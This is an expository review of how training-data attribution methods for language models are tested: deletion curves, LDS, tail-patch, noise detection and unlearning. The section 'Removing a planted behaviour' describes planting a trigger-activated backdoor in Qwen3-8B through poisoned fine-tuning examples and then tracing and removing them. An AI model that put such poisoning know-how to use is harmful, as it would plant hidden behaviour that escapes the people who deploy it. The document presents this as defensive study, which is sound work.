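The largest model that Yeh and colleagues identified by name and size in their deletion-curve results had hundreds of millions of parameters, and most of their curves came from much smaller models. Later removal tests cover language models with 300 million to eight billion parameters. Most of these tests rank the training data once for many test examples and use one to three removal sizes, so they don't produce full deletion curves for single predictions. But they show whether two choices from the 2022 experiments, using the first layer and using the ordinary training loss, also work well elsewhere.

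### Finding mislabelled examples

Vitel and Chhabra tested the choice of layer on RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks that includes entailment, sentiment and paraphrase detection. For each task they drew up to 4,500 training examples, reduced the labels to two classes and flipped 20% of them at random. The test then had four steps:

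1. Fine-tune the model on the noisy data for ten epochs and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
2. Score every training example for each of 500 validation examples. Do this separately for the word embeddings, for four groups of attention layers (the layers in between, which combine information from different words) and for the classification head, which is the last layer.
3. Average the scores over the validation examples and remove the 30% of training examples with the lowest averages.
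4. Fine-tune again from the same starting point and measure accuracy on 500 test examples.

They repeated this with ten seeds, which also changed the selection of examples. As controls, they removed a random 30% of the examples, or used the known answers to remove all the mislabelled examples and enough correctly labelled ones to reach 30%.

The table gives Mistral 7B's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight tasks. DataInf is an influence function that avoids inverting a large matrix, but it needed too much computation for the embeddings. The last column gives the accuracy when the scores are combined by voting instead of averaging.

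| Layers used for the scores | TracIn, averaged | DataInf, averaged | TracIn, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | not computed | 77.6 |
| Attention layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 78.6 |
| Attention layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 77.7 |
| Attention layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 77.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 69.8 | 77.7 |

Random removal gave 73.6%, and removing all the mislabelled examples gave 81.9%. With averaged scores, the last layer did over three points worse than random removal. The early attention layers did best, but with TracIn the word embeddings were only about a point behind. The ten-word version of TracIn-WE reached 75.1%, which was better than the full embeddings and almost the same as the first group of attention layers.

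The results on the other models are similar, with some exceptions. The best combination of method and layers always used attention layers, but on RoBERTa-Large it used the last quarter (layers 18–23) rather than the early or middle ones. Among the versions of TracIn alone, one that used word embeddings won the most comparisons on RoBERTa-Large and Llama, while attention layers won the most on Qwen and Mistral. With TracIn, the classification head came last or tied for last on all four models. These results are consistent with Yeh and colleagues' claim about the last layer, but not with their claim that the first is generally the best.

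The best layers also depend on the task. In a separate test without removals, Vitel and Chhabra checked whether scores could match mathematics and grammar questions with training examples of the same kind. Qwen and Mistral generally did best with layers 20 to 24, later than the best layers for finding mislabelled examples.

### Averaging and voting

Changing how the scores are combined made a larger difference on Mistral than changing the layer. In the voting method, each validation example gives the most votes to the training example with the lowest score, one fewer to the next, and so on until it has no votes left. The method then removes the training examples with the most votes. Each layer votes separately, and validation examples that the model got wrong do not vote. Voting raised the classification head's result from 70.2% to 77.7%, the same as the late attention layers and slightly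 above the word embeddings.

Averaging may hurt last-layer TracIn because scores of opposite sign cancel. Last-layer scores depend so heavily on labels and training errors that a mislabelled training example can look like a strong opponent of the validation examples in one class and a strong proponent of those in the other. Voting counts only the lowest scores, so positive scores can't offset them. Consistent with this explanation, TracIn often placed many mislabelled examples at both ends of the ranking.

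This problem can't explain the last layer's flat curves in the 2022 paper, because Yeh and colleagues ranked separately for each test example, without averaging. But it does affect the layer comparison on GLUE, which partly measures how much averaging degrades each layer's scores.

### One prediction or a whole validation set

The two studies also had different goals. Yeh and colleagues removed up to 100 comments to change one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed about 1,350 examples to improve accuracy on a whole task. A training example that matters for only one prediction has little effect on an average over 500 validation examples. Word embeddings may therefore be best for explaining single predictions, and attention layers best for cleaning a dataset.

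Another difference is that Vitel and Chhabra froze the word embeddings that TracIn-WE scored, whereas the main 2022 experiments trained them. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, here in the attention layers. The GLUE results are good evidence about LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, but they may understate how well word embeddings would do if they were trained too.

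One could separate these explanations by drawing the original deletion curves for a larger model, once with LoRA and once with all the weights trained. If the embeddings still performed best for single predictions under LoRA, the difference would come from the validation set. If they performed best only when all the weights were trained, it would come from freezing the embeddings.

### Cancellation and a counterexample

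Yeh and colleagues (2022) had attributed the last layer's weakness to cancellation, where training examples push a parameter in opposite directions and still get large scores. Vitel and Chhabra measured cancellation from gradients instead of scores, dividing the total size of the examples' gradients by the size of their net effect. As the 2022 explanation predicts, this ratio was lowest for the word embeddings, at 2.2 on RoBERTa-Large, 2.9 on Llama and 3.5 on Mistral. The low ratio is partly automatic, because a word that occurs in only one training example has no other gradient to cancel with.

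The ratio was a poor predictor of accuracy after removal. Within each group of layers, its rank correlation with accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.3, whereas the cancellation effect would make it clearly negative. These correlations compare different runs for the same layers, so they don't directly test whether layers with more cancellation do worse. The averages for whole layers are better evidence of that. Llama's classification head was the worst choice even though its ratio was only 3.1, almost as low as the embeddings' and lower than that of any group of attention layers. On Mistral, the head had the highest ratio and also did poorly, so cancellation could explain the result on Mistral but not on Llama.

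Vitel and Chhabra also prove that including a parameter with strong cancellation can improve attribution. A small example shows how. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training set has one mislabelled and one correctly labelled example with these gradients:

| Training example | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | −1 | −3 |
| Correctly labelled | 2 | 3 |

The gradients for the second parameter cancel completely. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 for both parameters, TracIn using only the first parameter gives the mislabelled example a score of −1 and the correct one a score of 2, a gap of 3. Including the second parameter changes the scores to −4 and 5 and widens the gap to 9, so the parameter with complete cancellation makes the two examples easier to tell apart.

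The theorem states that some validation example like this exists, and its proof assumes that the two parameters' gradients agree in direction for at least some validation examples. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that adding the second parameter can do harm for others. If the validation example's gradient for the second parameter is −0.5, both training examples score 0.5 and the gap disappears. If it is −2, the scores are 5 and −4. The gap is 9 again, but now the mislabelled example appears to be the helpful one. The theorem applies only to the size of the gap, so this reversal would count as an improvement.

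The result therefore rules out the claim that parameters with strong cancellation always make attribution worse. It doesn't show how often they do, and the original argument was about what tends to happen. The experiments are stronger evidence against that argument than the theorem is.

### Llama and random removal

On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layers clearly beat random removal. Random removal gave an average accuracy of 76.3% over the eight tasks, and the best combinations gave about 76.0%. Removing all the mislabelled examples gave 82.2%, so accuracy could be improved, but removal based on the rankings left too many of those examples in the training data.

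The average hides large differences between tasks. With DataInf on the second group of attention layers, for instance, accuracy was 6.7 points above random removal on RTE. But it was 2.7 points below random removal on QQP, a paraphrase task, and 3.3 points below on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, so a study that used only RTE would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Vitel and Chhabra suggest that the failure may be due to Llama having fewer attention layers, 16 compared with 24 to 32 in the other three models. The experiment has only one model of each depth, so it can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of the models' many other differences. They also found that Llama's scores spread the mislabelled examples more widely across the ranking, but this mostly describes the failure rather than explaining it.

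In a follow-up, they computed scores from only one part of the eighth and ninth attention layers, chosen because its scores had identified the most mislabelled examples. A few methods then ranked slightly better than random removal. The best, cosine similarity with voting, had an average rank of 6.8 among the roughly twenty options, compared with 9.4 for random removal. But the ranks varied widely, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 6.0 respectively, and choosing layers this way requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

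### Removing documents that teach facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* runs a removal test on facts instead of class labels. The test uses FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of about 1.56 million short training texts, each with a word or phrase blanked out. For each test fact, the benchmark also lists the training texts that state it. The experimenters fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and chose 50 facts that it answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards.

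The training texts listed for these 50 facts number 11,522. To compare methods fairly, the experimenters removed exactly 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 texts for each method. They removed the top-ranked text for each fact, then the second for each, and so on, skipping any they had already removed. They then fine-tuned again from the pretrained weights with eight seeds.

With ten rankings, three removal sizes and eight seeds, removing the texts for all 50 facts at once takes 240 runs, while testing each fact separately would take 12,000. But a text removed for one fact may also affect another, as in the similar test on diffusion models.

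The baseline came from eight models with the same seeds and nothing removed. On average, they answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly, while the original model answered all of them. An earlier test of TRAK on this benchmark used the original model's 100% as the baseline, which would add 14 points to every method's apparent effect.

### A different loss

The main change in this experiment was to the loss used for the scores. The models trained with the usual loss, called cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* when the model gives the correct token a probability *p*. For the scores, the experimenters replaced it with the negative log-odds:

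−ln [p / (1 − p)]

To compare the two gradients, differentiate both losses with respect to *p*. Cross-entropy gives −1/*p*, and the negative log-odds gives −1/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. So for each token,

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is half the size of the log-odds gradient for a token with a probability of 0.50, and a hundredth of the size for one with a probability of 0.99. If two texts were otherwise equally relevant, the one with the 0.50 token would score fifty times as high as the one with the 0.99 token.

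This is a problem because learning a text is often what makes a model confident about it. The log-odds loss and the tracked importance of Tsai and colleagues both avoid this problem, but the log-odds loss needs only the finished model. For TRAK, the change amounts to leaving out a factor of one minus the average probability of the text's answer tokens.

The table shows results for the largest removal, 0.7% of the training data. Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of the gradients, and BM25 is a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. Drops are in percentage points, with standard errors over the retraining seeds. "Related facts" are facts outside the 50 that have the same relation as one of them, such as another person's birthplace.

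| Texts removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on related facts | Share of listed texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 ± 2 | 4 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 ± 4 | 12 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 30 ± 2 | 11 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 ± 2 | 15 | 27% |
| Grad-Dot, cross-entropy | 7 ± 3 | 3 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds | 22 ± 3 | 8 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 ± 5 | 2 | 76% |
| All texts listed for the facts | 9 ± 3 | 1 | 100% |

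The new loss improved the results of all three attribution methods and made TRAK's effect almost five times as large. TRAK was far behind EK-FAC with the original loss but close to it with the new one. A comparison of attribution methods can therefore depend heavily on the choice of loss, even though that choice is unrelated to how the methods differ.

TRAK's original curve is flat, with drops of 9, 10 and 8 points at the three sizes, so removing nearly six times as many texts did not increase the drop. With log-odds, the drop grew from 13 to 28 to 40 points. For EK-FAC, the advantage of the new loss was only three points at 5,000 removals and became clear at the largest size. Scoring each text by only its ten highest-scoring tokens made little difference here, although it had greatly improved the search for documents about invented facts.

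The error bars account for variation across the eight seeds but not for the choice of facts. If 40% of 50 facts change from right to wrong, the sampling error from the facts alone is about 7 points. TRAK's improvement of 32 points is much larger than that, but EK-FAC's lead over TRAK is not.

### Why the texts that state a fact matter so little

Removing every text listed for the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the texts retrieved by BM25, which included three quarters of the listed ones, lowered it by about as much, given the large error on that result. Removing the texts chosen by the attribution methods had a larger effect, at least with the log-odds loss, although these included far fewer of the listed texts. Redundancy among the listed texts can't explain why removing all of them had a smaller effect, since none of them remained.

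The rankings on related facts partly explain this. Removing the texts that EK-FAC chose with log-odds lowered accuracy on related facts by 15 points, while no method changed accuracy on unrelated facts by more than 4 points. The top-ranked texts seem to include many that teach the model how to answer a type of question, for example by showing which kinds of places can be birthplaces, so removing them makes the model worse at that type of question in general.

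One may not want to count this as influence on a particular fact. Subtracting the drop on related facts reduces Grad-Dot with log-odds to 14 points and BM25 to 13, so Grad-Dot's advantage nearly disappears. TRAK and EK-FAC still have drops of 28 and 29. This correction is crude because the 50 facts were chosen for being learned early, and other facts may respond differently. A direct control would remove the same number of random texts with the same relations, but the experiment has no random-removal test.

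Pretraining may also have contributed. The pretrained model got these facts wrong, but it could still have ranked the right answer second or third. Learning how to answer birthplace questions in general might then be enough to make the right answer rank first, even without a text that states it.

### Removing a planted behaviour

The clearest success for a removal test on a larger model comes from an experiment where the cause was known. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, by fine-tuning it on science questions that included poisoned examples. The poisoned examples trained it to give a particular wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain kind of context. Other examples paired the same trigger in different contexts with the correct answer. The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate the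 backdoor and answered about 94% of the control questions correctly.

They then used several attribution methods to look for the poisoned examples, each with four targets: the answer token's logit, its margin over the strongest alternative, the loss averaged over the whole response, and the loss averaged over only the explanation. The table shows how well TracIn did with each target.

| Target | Average precision | Poisoned share of the top 10% |
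|---|---|---|
| Answer logit | 0.87 | 84% |
| Answer margin | 0.78 | 75% |
| Response loss | 0.48 | 50% |
| Explanation loss | 0.10 | 11% |
| Random ranking | 0.11 | 11% |

When Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of training examples ranked by TracIn with the answer logit and fine-tuned again, the planted behaviour fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. The model gets around 6% of ordinary questions wrong, so the remaining 5% may be mostly ordinary mistakes.

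The results for random ranking suggest that about a tenth of the training examples were poisoned. If so, the removal left roughly 16% of the poisoned examples, apparently too few to teach the behaviour. Removal by response loss would have left about half of them, and removal by explanation loss or at random almost nine tenths. Li and colleagues report that when a ranking found more of the poisoned examples, removing the examples it selected generally weakened the behaviour more.

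Harmless examples in this experiment contained the same triggers, so matching words would not have been enough to exclude them. TracIn with the answer logit wrongly selected 0.1% of these examples, compared with 10% for random selection. A method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts selected 21%, apparently because of the trigger itself.

The choice of method also mattered. With the same answer logit, a single gradient comparison had an average precision of only 0.22, TRAK 0.19 and LESS 0.18. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, which may come from before the model had fully learned the poisoned examples. By the end of training, the model may have been so confident about these examples that their cross-entropy gradients had almost vanished. If that is why the other methods did worse, the log-odds loss might help here too. It would not fully explain LESS's low precision,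 because LESS in its original form also uses several checkpoints.

The experiment used only one removal size, so it doesn't show how few deletions would have been enough. A deletion curve with removals of 1%, 2% and 5% would show whether the behaviour fades gradually or disappears suddenly once the poison drops below some level. The experiment was also an easy case in some ways, because the behaviour had a single cause that made up a large share of a small dataset. Unwanted behaviour that a model picks up by accident may come from many weak influences spread over much more data.

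### Pretraining data and long answers

Researchers can now compute attribution scores for much larger models than they can practically retrain. *LoRIF* describes a method that stores each training gradient as the product of two thin matrices and keeps only the strongest directions of the Hessian. The method needs up to 20 times less storage than an earlier one, and made it possible to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. But the paper's group-removal test uses a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, so a good result there is only indirect evidence about a model more than 500 times as large.

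The tests on GLUE, FTRACE-TREX and the planted backdoor removed only fine-tuning data, so they didn't measure the influence of pretraining data, the source of most of a large model's knowledge. Deleting pretraining documents may have a weaker effect, since many documents can contain the same information and each is a tiny part of the whole. Researchers could repeat both stages of training after a deletion with small language models, as Bae and colleagues did with handwritten digits, but the results might not apply to large models.

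All these tests also measured short outputs, such as a class, a name or the letter of an answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* lists this among its limitations, because attribution for single tokens ignores how the tokens of a longer answer depend on one another. It also isn't obvious what a deletion curve should plot for a long answer. If removing some documents lowers the probability of one crucial word in a 200-word answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged, the average loss per word rises by only 0.011, although the answer may now be wrong.

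One could measure only the crucial word, but someone has to choose it, and an answer may contain several claims that the model learned from different documents. One could also have the retrained model write a new answer, then check whether it still makes the claim. That would avoid counting a harmless change of wording as an effect, but add the randomness of text generation to the retraining noise.

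## Other tests of attribution and what they measure instead

A deletion curve requires training new models for every attribution method and every prediction. The most common alternative, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), deletes examples at random, so the same models can be reused across methods and predictions. Other tests remove one example at a time, train further on the top examples instead of removing them, or require no retraining. These tests measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

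### The linear datamodeling score

LDS comes from the 2023 paper that introduced TRAK. It measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models trained on random parts of the data. *LoRIF* computes it for GPT-2 in four steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data.
2. Train five models on each subset and average their outputs on the test passage.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the predicted output.
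4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

For a test example z′, attribution scores τ and subsets S₁ to S_M, the formula is

LDS(z′) = ρ( [Σ_{z∈S₁} τ(z, z′), …, Σ_{z∈S_M} τ(z, z′)], [F(S₁), …, F(S_M)] )

Here F(S) is the average output on z′ of the models trained on S, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Papers usually report the correlation averaged over many test examples.

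The *LoRIF* test used the same 500 trained models for every attribution method and all 487 test passages. Researchers can also share such models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* comes with public outputs from 12,000 CIFAR-10 networks and 8,000 models for each of two language tasks, so anyone can compute LDS for a new method on these tasks without retraining. Heo and colleagues used an earlier public collection for their LDS results on GPT-2, but had to train new models for their removal test.

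LDS is also less sensitive than a deletion curve to how one measures the output. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) expresses each subset's output as a change from a full-data baseline, but an error in that baseline would shift all the outputs equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Probabilities and logits also give nearly the same ranking, so saturation matters much less.

### Random subsets and the top of the ranking

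LDS depends on all the scores because a random half of the data contains examples from every part of the ranking, while a deletion curve depends only on which examples are at the two ends.

A hypothetical case shows how far the two tests can disagree. Suppose 25,000 training examples each raise an output by a small amount *a*, and another 25,000 each lower it by *a*. Ten more examples each raise it by 50*a*, and all the effects add up. One attribution method identifies the ten strong examples and gives all the others a score of zero. A second method scores the weak examples correctly but gives the strong ones zero.

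| Examples the method scores correctly | Correlation over random halves | Fall after removing top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten strong ones | 0.58 | 500*a* | about 500*a* | about 500*a* |
| The weak ones | 0.82 | 10*a* | 100*a* | 1,000*a* |

The second method has the better linear datamodeling score (LDS) because the weak examples together cause two thirds of the variance in the prediction between models trained on random halves of the data. But the first method is better for changing the prediction by deleting up to 100 examples.

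The *LoRIF* experiments give a milder example. LoRIF had an LDS of 0.343 on GPT-2, compared with 0.312 for LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on. Removing the top 128 of 232,585 training passages for each of ten test passages raised perplexity by 0.87 with LoRIF's list and 0.90 with LoGRA's, a difference too small to show which method did better. Among the proponent removals, LoRIF had a clear lead only when a quarter of the data was removed (13.1 against 12.7). A test with more than ten passages might have shown a difference for smaller removals too.

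Redundant examples can also make the tests disagree. In the ridge regression with four identical examples, the prediction rises with the number of copies in the training set. The summed scores rise too, so they rank the subsets perfectly and LDS is 1. But the same sums greatly underestimate the effect of removing all four copies. Random halves seldom reveal such failures for larger groups, since only about one half in a million omits all of 20 copies. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that training sets can affect an output in quite different ways and still give the same individual scores. LDS uses only those scores, so it can't distinguish them.

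Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, that LDS can't evaluate attribution for one particular trained model. They found that scores computed from untrained networks were still informative on a range of tasks, so some of what attribution methods pick up may come from the data and the architecture rather than from what a particular model learned.

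### How noise lowers the score

Retraining noise makes a deletion curve less precise, but with enough test examples the errors tend to average out. With LDS, the noise pushes the result towards zero, and adding test examples or subsets doesn't help. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

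Here *R* is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the noise-to-signal ratio for a single run. The noise is unrelated to the predicted outputs, so it doesn't change their covariance with the actual outputs. But it increases the standard deviation of the actual outputs, which the correlation divides by.

For the typical CIFAR-10 image, λ is 3.43. With five models per subset, the observed correlation is about 0.77 times the true one (1/√1.686), so a perfect method would score 0.77 and a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score 0.39. With one model per subset, the factor is 0.48. For the fine-tuned language models, the factor with five models per subset is 0.98 for BERT and 0.96 for GPT-2.

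For a given test example, the factor is the same for every attribution method, so comparing LDS values within a study is mostly safe. Comparing them across studies is less safe when the studies trained different numbers of models per subset.

Correcting for the noise requires at least two models per subset. The differences between models trained on the same subset give an estimate of the noise variance. One then subtracts that variance, divided by *R*, from the variance of the averaged outputs and recalculates the correlation. The formula applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the paper converts the result to a rank correlation by assuming that predicted and actual outputs are jointly normal. In 220 settings, the observed difference between the two correlations was within 0.006 of the difference this assumption implies.

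The paper used this method to estimate, from two models per subset, what LDS would be with five. These estimates were as accurate as the usual calculation but needed two to five times fewer retrainings. Rank correlations from few subsets are also too low on average, so a second correction adjusts for the number of subsets. With ten subsets, for example, a true value of 0.50 would come out at about 0.46. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as those from 96 without it.

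### Counting flips and removing single examples

A brittleness test measures how many top proponents one must remove before the retrained model's prediction changes. Ilyas and colleagues estimated this number for individual images, while Bae and colleagues plotted the share of predictions that had flipped at each removal size. If flips become steadily more likely as more proponents are removed, a binary search over a range of 1,000 can find the number in about ten rounds of retraining.

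The result is useful even if the attribution method is poor. If removing 30 examples reliably flips a prediction, then 30 are enough, whichever method found them, though a better method might find a smaller set.

Because only flips count, a method can score better on the test despite having a smaller average effect. Suppose two comments start with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 for the correct class. Removing one method's proponents lowers these to 0.45 and 0.93, which gives one flip and an average DEL+ of −0.06. Removing the other method's proponents lowers them to 0.51 and 0.60, which gives no flips but an average DEL+ of about −0.20.

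Leave-one-out agreement, which compares the scores with the effects of removing single examples, is closer to LDS. In the *LoRIF* test of 50 single removals, LoRIF did better than LoGRA, as it did on LDS. Because the experimenters chose the 50 sequences at random from 1,024, the test gives little information about the top of the ranking. For any one passage, there is about a 60% chance that the 50 included none of its ten most influential sequences.

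The effect of removing a single record is also easily lost in the noise from retraining. *RL-IF* (2026) found this in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from records of its own actions, and added an LDS test that removes random groups of 4,096 records. Even perfect agreement between predicted and measured effects wouldn't guarantee a good deletion curve, because near-copies that remain in the training data can mask the influence of the records removed.

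### Training on the top examples instead of removing them

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* uses a test called tail-patch, because its model of eight billion parameters and training corpus of 160 billion tokens are far too large for repeated retraining. Tail-patch trains the finished model for one more step on a single top proponent and measures the rise in the probability of the target answer. The score is this rise averaged over the top ten proponents for each of 5,415 facts, which takes about 54,000 single training steps for each attribution method.

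*LoRIF* uses a faster version from *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), which trains on all the top examples in one batch. That made it possible to test attribution for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model.

Tail-patch measures what a model would gain from more training on an example, which can be very different from what it would lose if it were trained without that example. Suppose a model learned a person's birthplace from one document and is now almost certain of it. Another training step on that document changes almost nothing, because the gradient is close to zero, but a model trained without the document might not know the answer. The reverse can happen when hundreds of documents state a fact that the model has only half learned. One more step on any of them may help, although removing that document from the training data would make no difference.

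The tail-patch test is also partly circular, because the gradient dot product in TracIn's formula estimates the effect of the same kind of training step. A method could therefore predict tail-patch results well without predicting the effects of removal. In practice, however, the dot product scored 0.41 on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, lower than LoGRA at 0.55 and LoRIF with less compressed gradients at 0.99. Compression and the optimiser's rescaling of gradients may explain part of the difference.

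On GPT-2, where both tests are practical, methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score. The clearest exception was representation similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts and uses no gradients. The other methods in this comparison all use gradients, so tail-patch may be a good substitute for LDS only among gradient-based methods.

### Finding planted errors

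Some tests require no retraining because the experimenters know which examples a method should find. In the most common one, they flip some training labels at random and check whether the method gives those examples low scores.

Vitel and Chhabra turned this into the noise detection rate, the share of all mislabelled examples that fall in the lowest-ranked *k*% of the training data. With *k* = 30, a random ranking would score about 30%. A perfect one would score 100%, since only 20% of their labels were wrong. The table gives the rank correlations they found between this rate and accuracy after removing the lowest-ranked 30% and fine-tuning again.

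| Method | How scores are combined | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | Averaging | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| TracIn | Averaging | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cosine similarity | Averaging | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| DataInf | Voting | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| TracIn | Voting | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cosine similarity | Voting | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The noise detection rate predicts accuracy much better than the cancellation ratio does, and well enough to discard weak methods early. But a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is too weak to choose reliably between two similar methods.

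The detection rate measures the share of wrong labels a method removes, but not which correctly labelled examples it removes with them. Suppose a training set has 4,500 examples, 900 of them with wrong labels, and 1,350 are removed. Random removal takes out about 270 wrong labels and 1,080 correct ones. A method with a detection rate of 60% takes out 540 wrong labels and 810 correct ones, but those 810 may be unusual examples whose removal makes the model worse. Something like this might explain why no method clearly beat random removal with Llama, even when it discarded many mislabelled examples.

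A method can also find wrong labels without explaining any prediction. Ranking the training examples by their loss would probably find many wrong labels, but the ranking would be the same for every test example. Last-layer TracIn has a similar weakness, yet with voting it was among the top-ranked options for cleaning Mistral's training data.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Another substitute for removal is to make the trained model forget the examples. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, do this with gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to raise the loss on a training dataset. Their method, UnTrac, then measures how much the loss on the test data rises. It needs one unlearning run for each training dataset. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test data once and measures how much worse the model gets on each training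 dataset.

They compared both with actual retraining on a three-billion-parameter T5 model. In one test, the model had to give the number that follows a given number, in digits. Each of the four training datasets had either the same task or a different one, with answers in either digits or words. The table shows each dataset's influence, standardised within each column, so only the relative values matter.

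| Training dataset | Retraining without it | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | Gradient dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 1.26 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Same task, different format | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Different task, same format | −1.06 | −0.57 | −1.10 | −1.68 |
| Different task, different format | −0.89 | −1.21 | −0.89 | 0.25 |

Both unlearning methods separated the relevant datasets from the irrelevant ones. But UnTrac ranked the irrelevant dataset with the same format above the one with a different format, while retraining gave the opposite order by a small margin. The same happened with a second set of tasks. Isonuma and Titov had anticipated this problem. Unlearning answers in digits may make a model worse at giving any answer in digits.

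One could test another attribution method by unlearning its top proponents and measuring how far the output falls. The main difficulty is deciding when to stop, because gradient ascent can keep raising the loss until the model is useless, whereas retraining ends when the usual recipe ends. Unlearning for only one step is tail-patch in reverse, and Isonuma and Titov show that a single step of plain gradient ascent approximates the gradient dot product. Unlearning each test output separately also requires more compute as the number of outputs grows. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* notes that such methods need a separate fine-tuning run for every generated image.

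### When the tests rank methods differently

*DATE-LM* compared the same methods on several practical tasks. One was to find a set of fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version added safe replies to toxic requests. Another task was to find the training texts that supported a fact. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Unsafe examples (average precision) | With safe replies added | Supporting texts in top 50 (recall) | Rank of first supporting text (mean reciprocal) |
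|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 | 0.965 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 | 0.991 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.303 |

LESS was the best at ranking one supporting text near the top but only third at finding many of them. It also fell from second to third on unsafe examples once the training data included safe replies. *DATE-LM* counts selecting a safe reply as a mistake. But a refusal of a toxic request may well affect how the model responds to similar requests, so giving that refusal a high score isn't necessarily an attribution error.

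LESS did no better than random choice at selecting fine-tuning data for three benchmarks. Models fine-tuned on its selections scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2, while those fine-tuned on random data averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6.

Results for representation similarity vary the most between tests. It found nearly all the unsafe examples in the easier *DATE-LM* task, but its LDS in the *LoRIF* experiments was only 0.01. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models and data differed. Still, unsafe texts resemble each other, and a method can find similar texts without predicting the effect of removing them.

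In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the search method BM25 was best at finding passages that state a fact, but the paper's own gradient method, TrackStar, had the highest tail-patch scores in the same experiment. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models and longer training.

The same test can give very different results with a different pool of candidates. When TRAK ranked supporting sentences against 300 distractors per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, the score was 0.001, and its tail-patch scores were negative.

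*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* points out that earlier benchmarks contradict each other on whether BM25 beats influence functions, and that they differ in too many ways to show why. Its experiments change one property at a time. For example, adding documents with the same wording as the test question but about an unrelated function reduced TRAK's recall to zero. BM25 still did well because each function had a unique name. *DATE-LM* replaced names in the supporting texts, and BM25's recall there was 0.31, half that of gradient cosine similarity.

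### Which test fits which question

| Question | Test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples should one delete to change this prediction? | Deletion curve | New models for every method, prediction and removal size |
| How few deletions are enough to flip it? | Brittleness test | Several rounds of retraining for every method and prediction |
| Do the scores predict how outputs change across different training sets? | LDS | Hundreds of models, which all methods and predictions can share |
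| Do the scores predict the effects of single examples? | Leave-one-out agreement | Many seeds for each removed example, also shareable |
| Which examples would strengthen this output with more training? | Tail-patch | One training step per example or batch |
| Can the method find wrong labels? | Noise detection rate | One model trained on data with known errors |
| Can the method find the texts that state a fact? | Recall or reciprocal rank | A list of the supporting texts |
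| Which of a few large datasets matters most to a model that is too large to retrain? | Unlearning | One unlearning run per training dataset, or one per test set |
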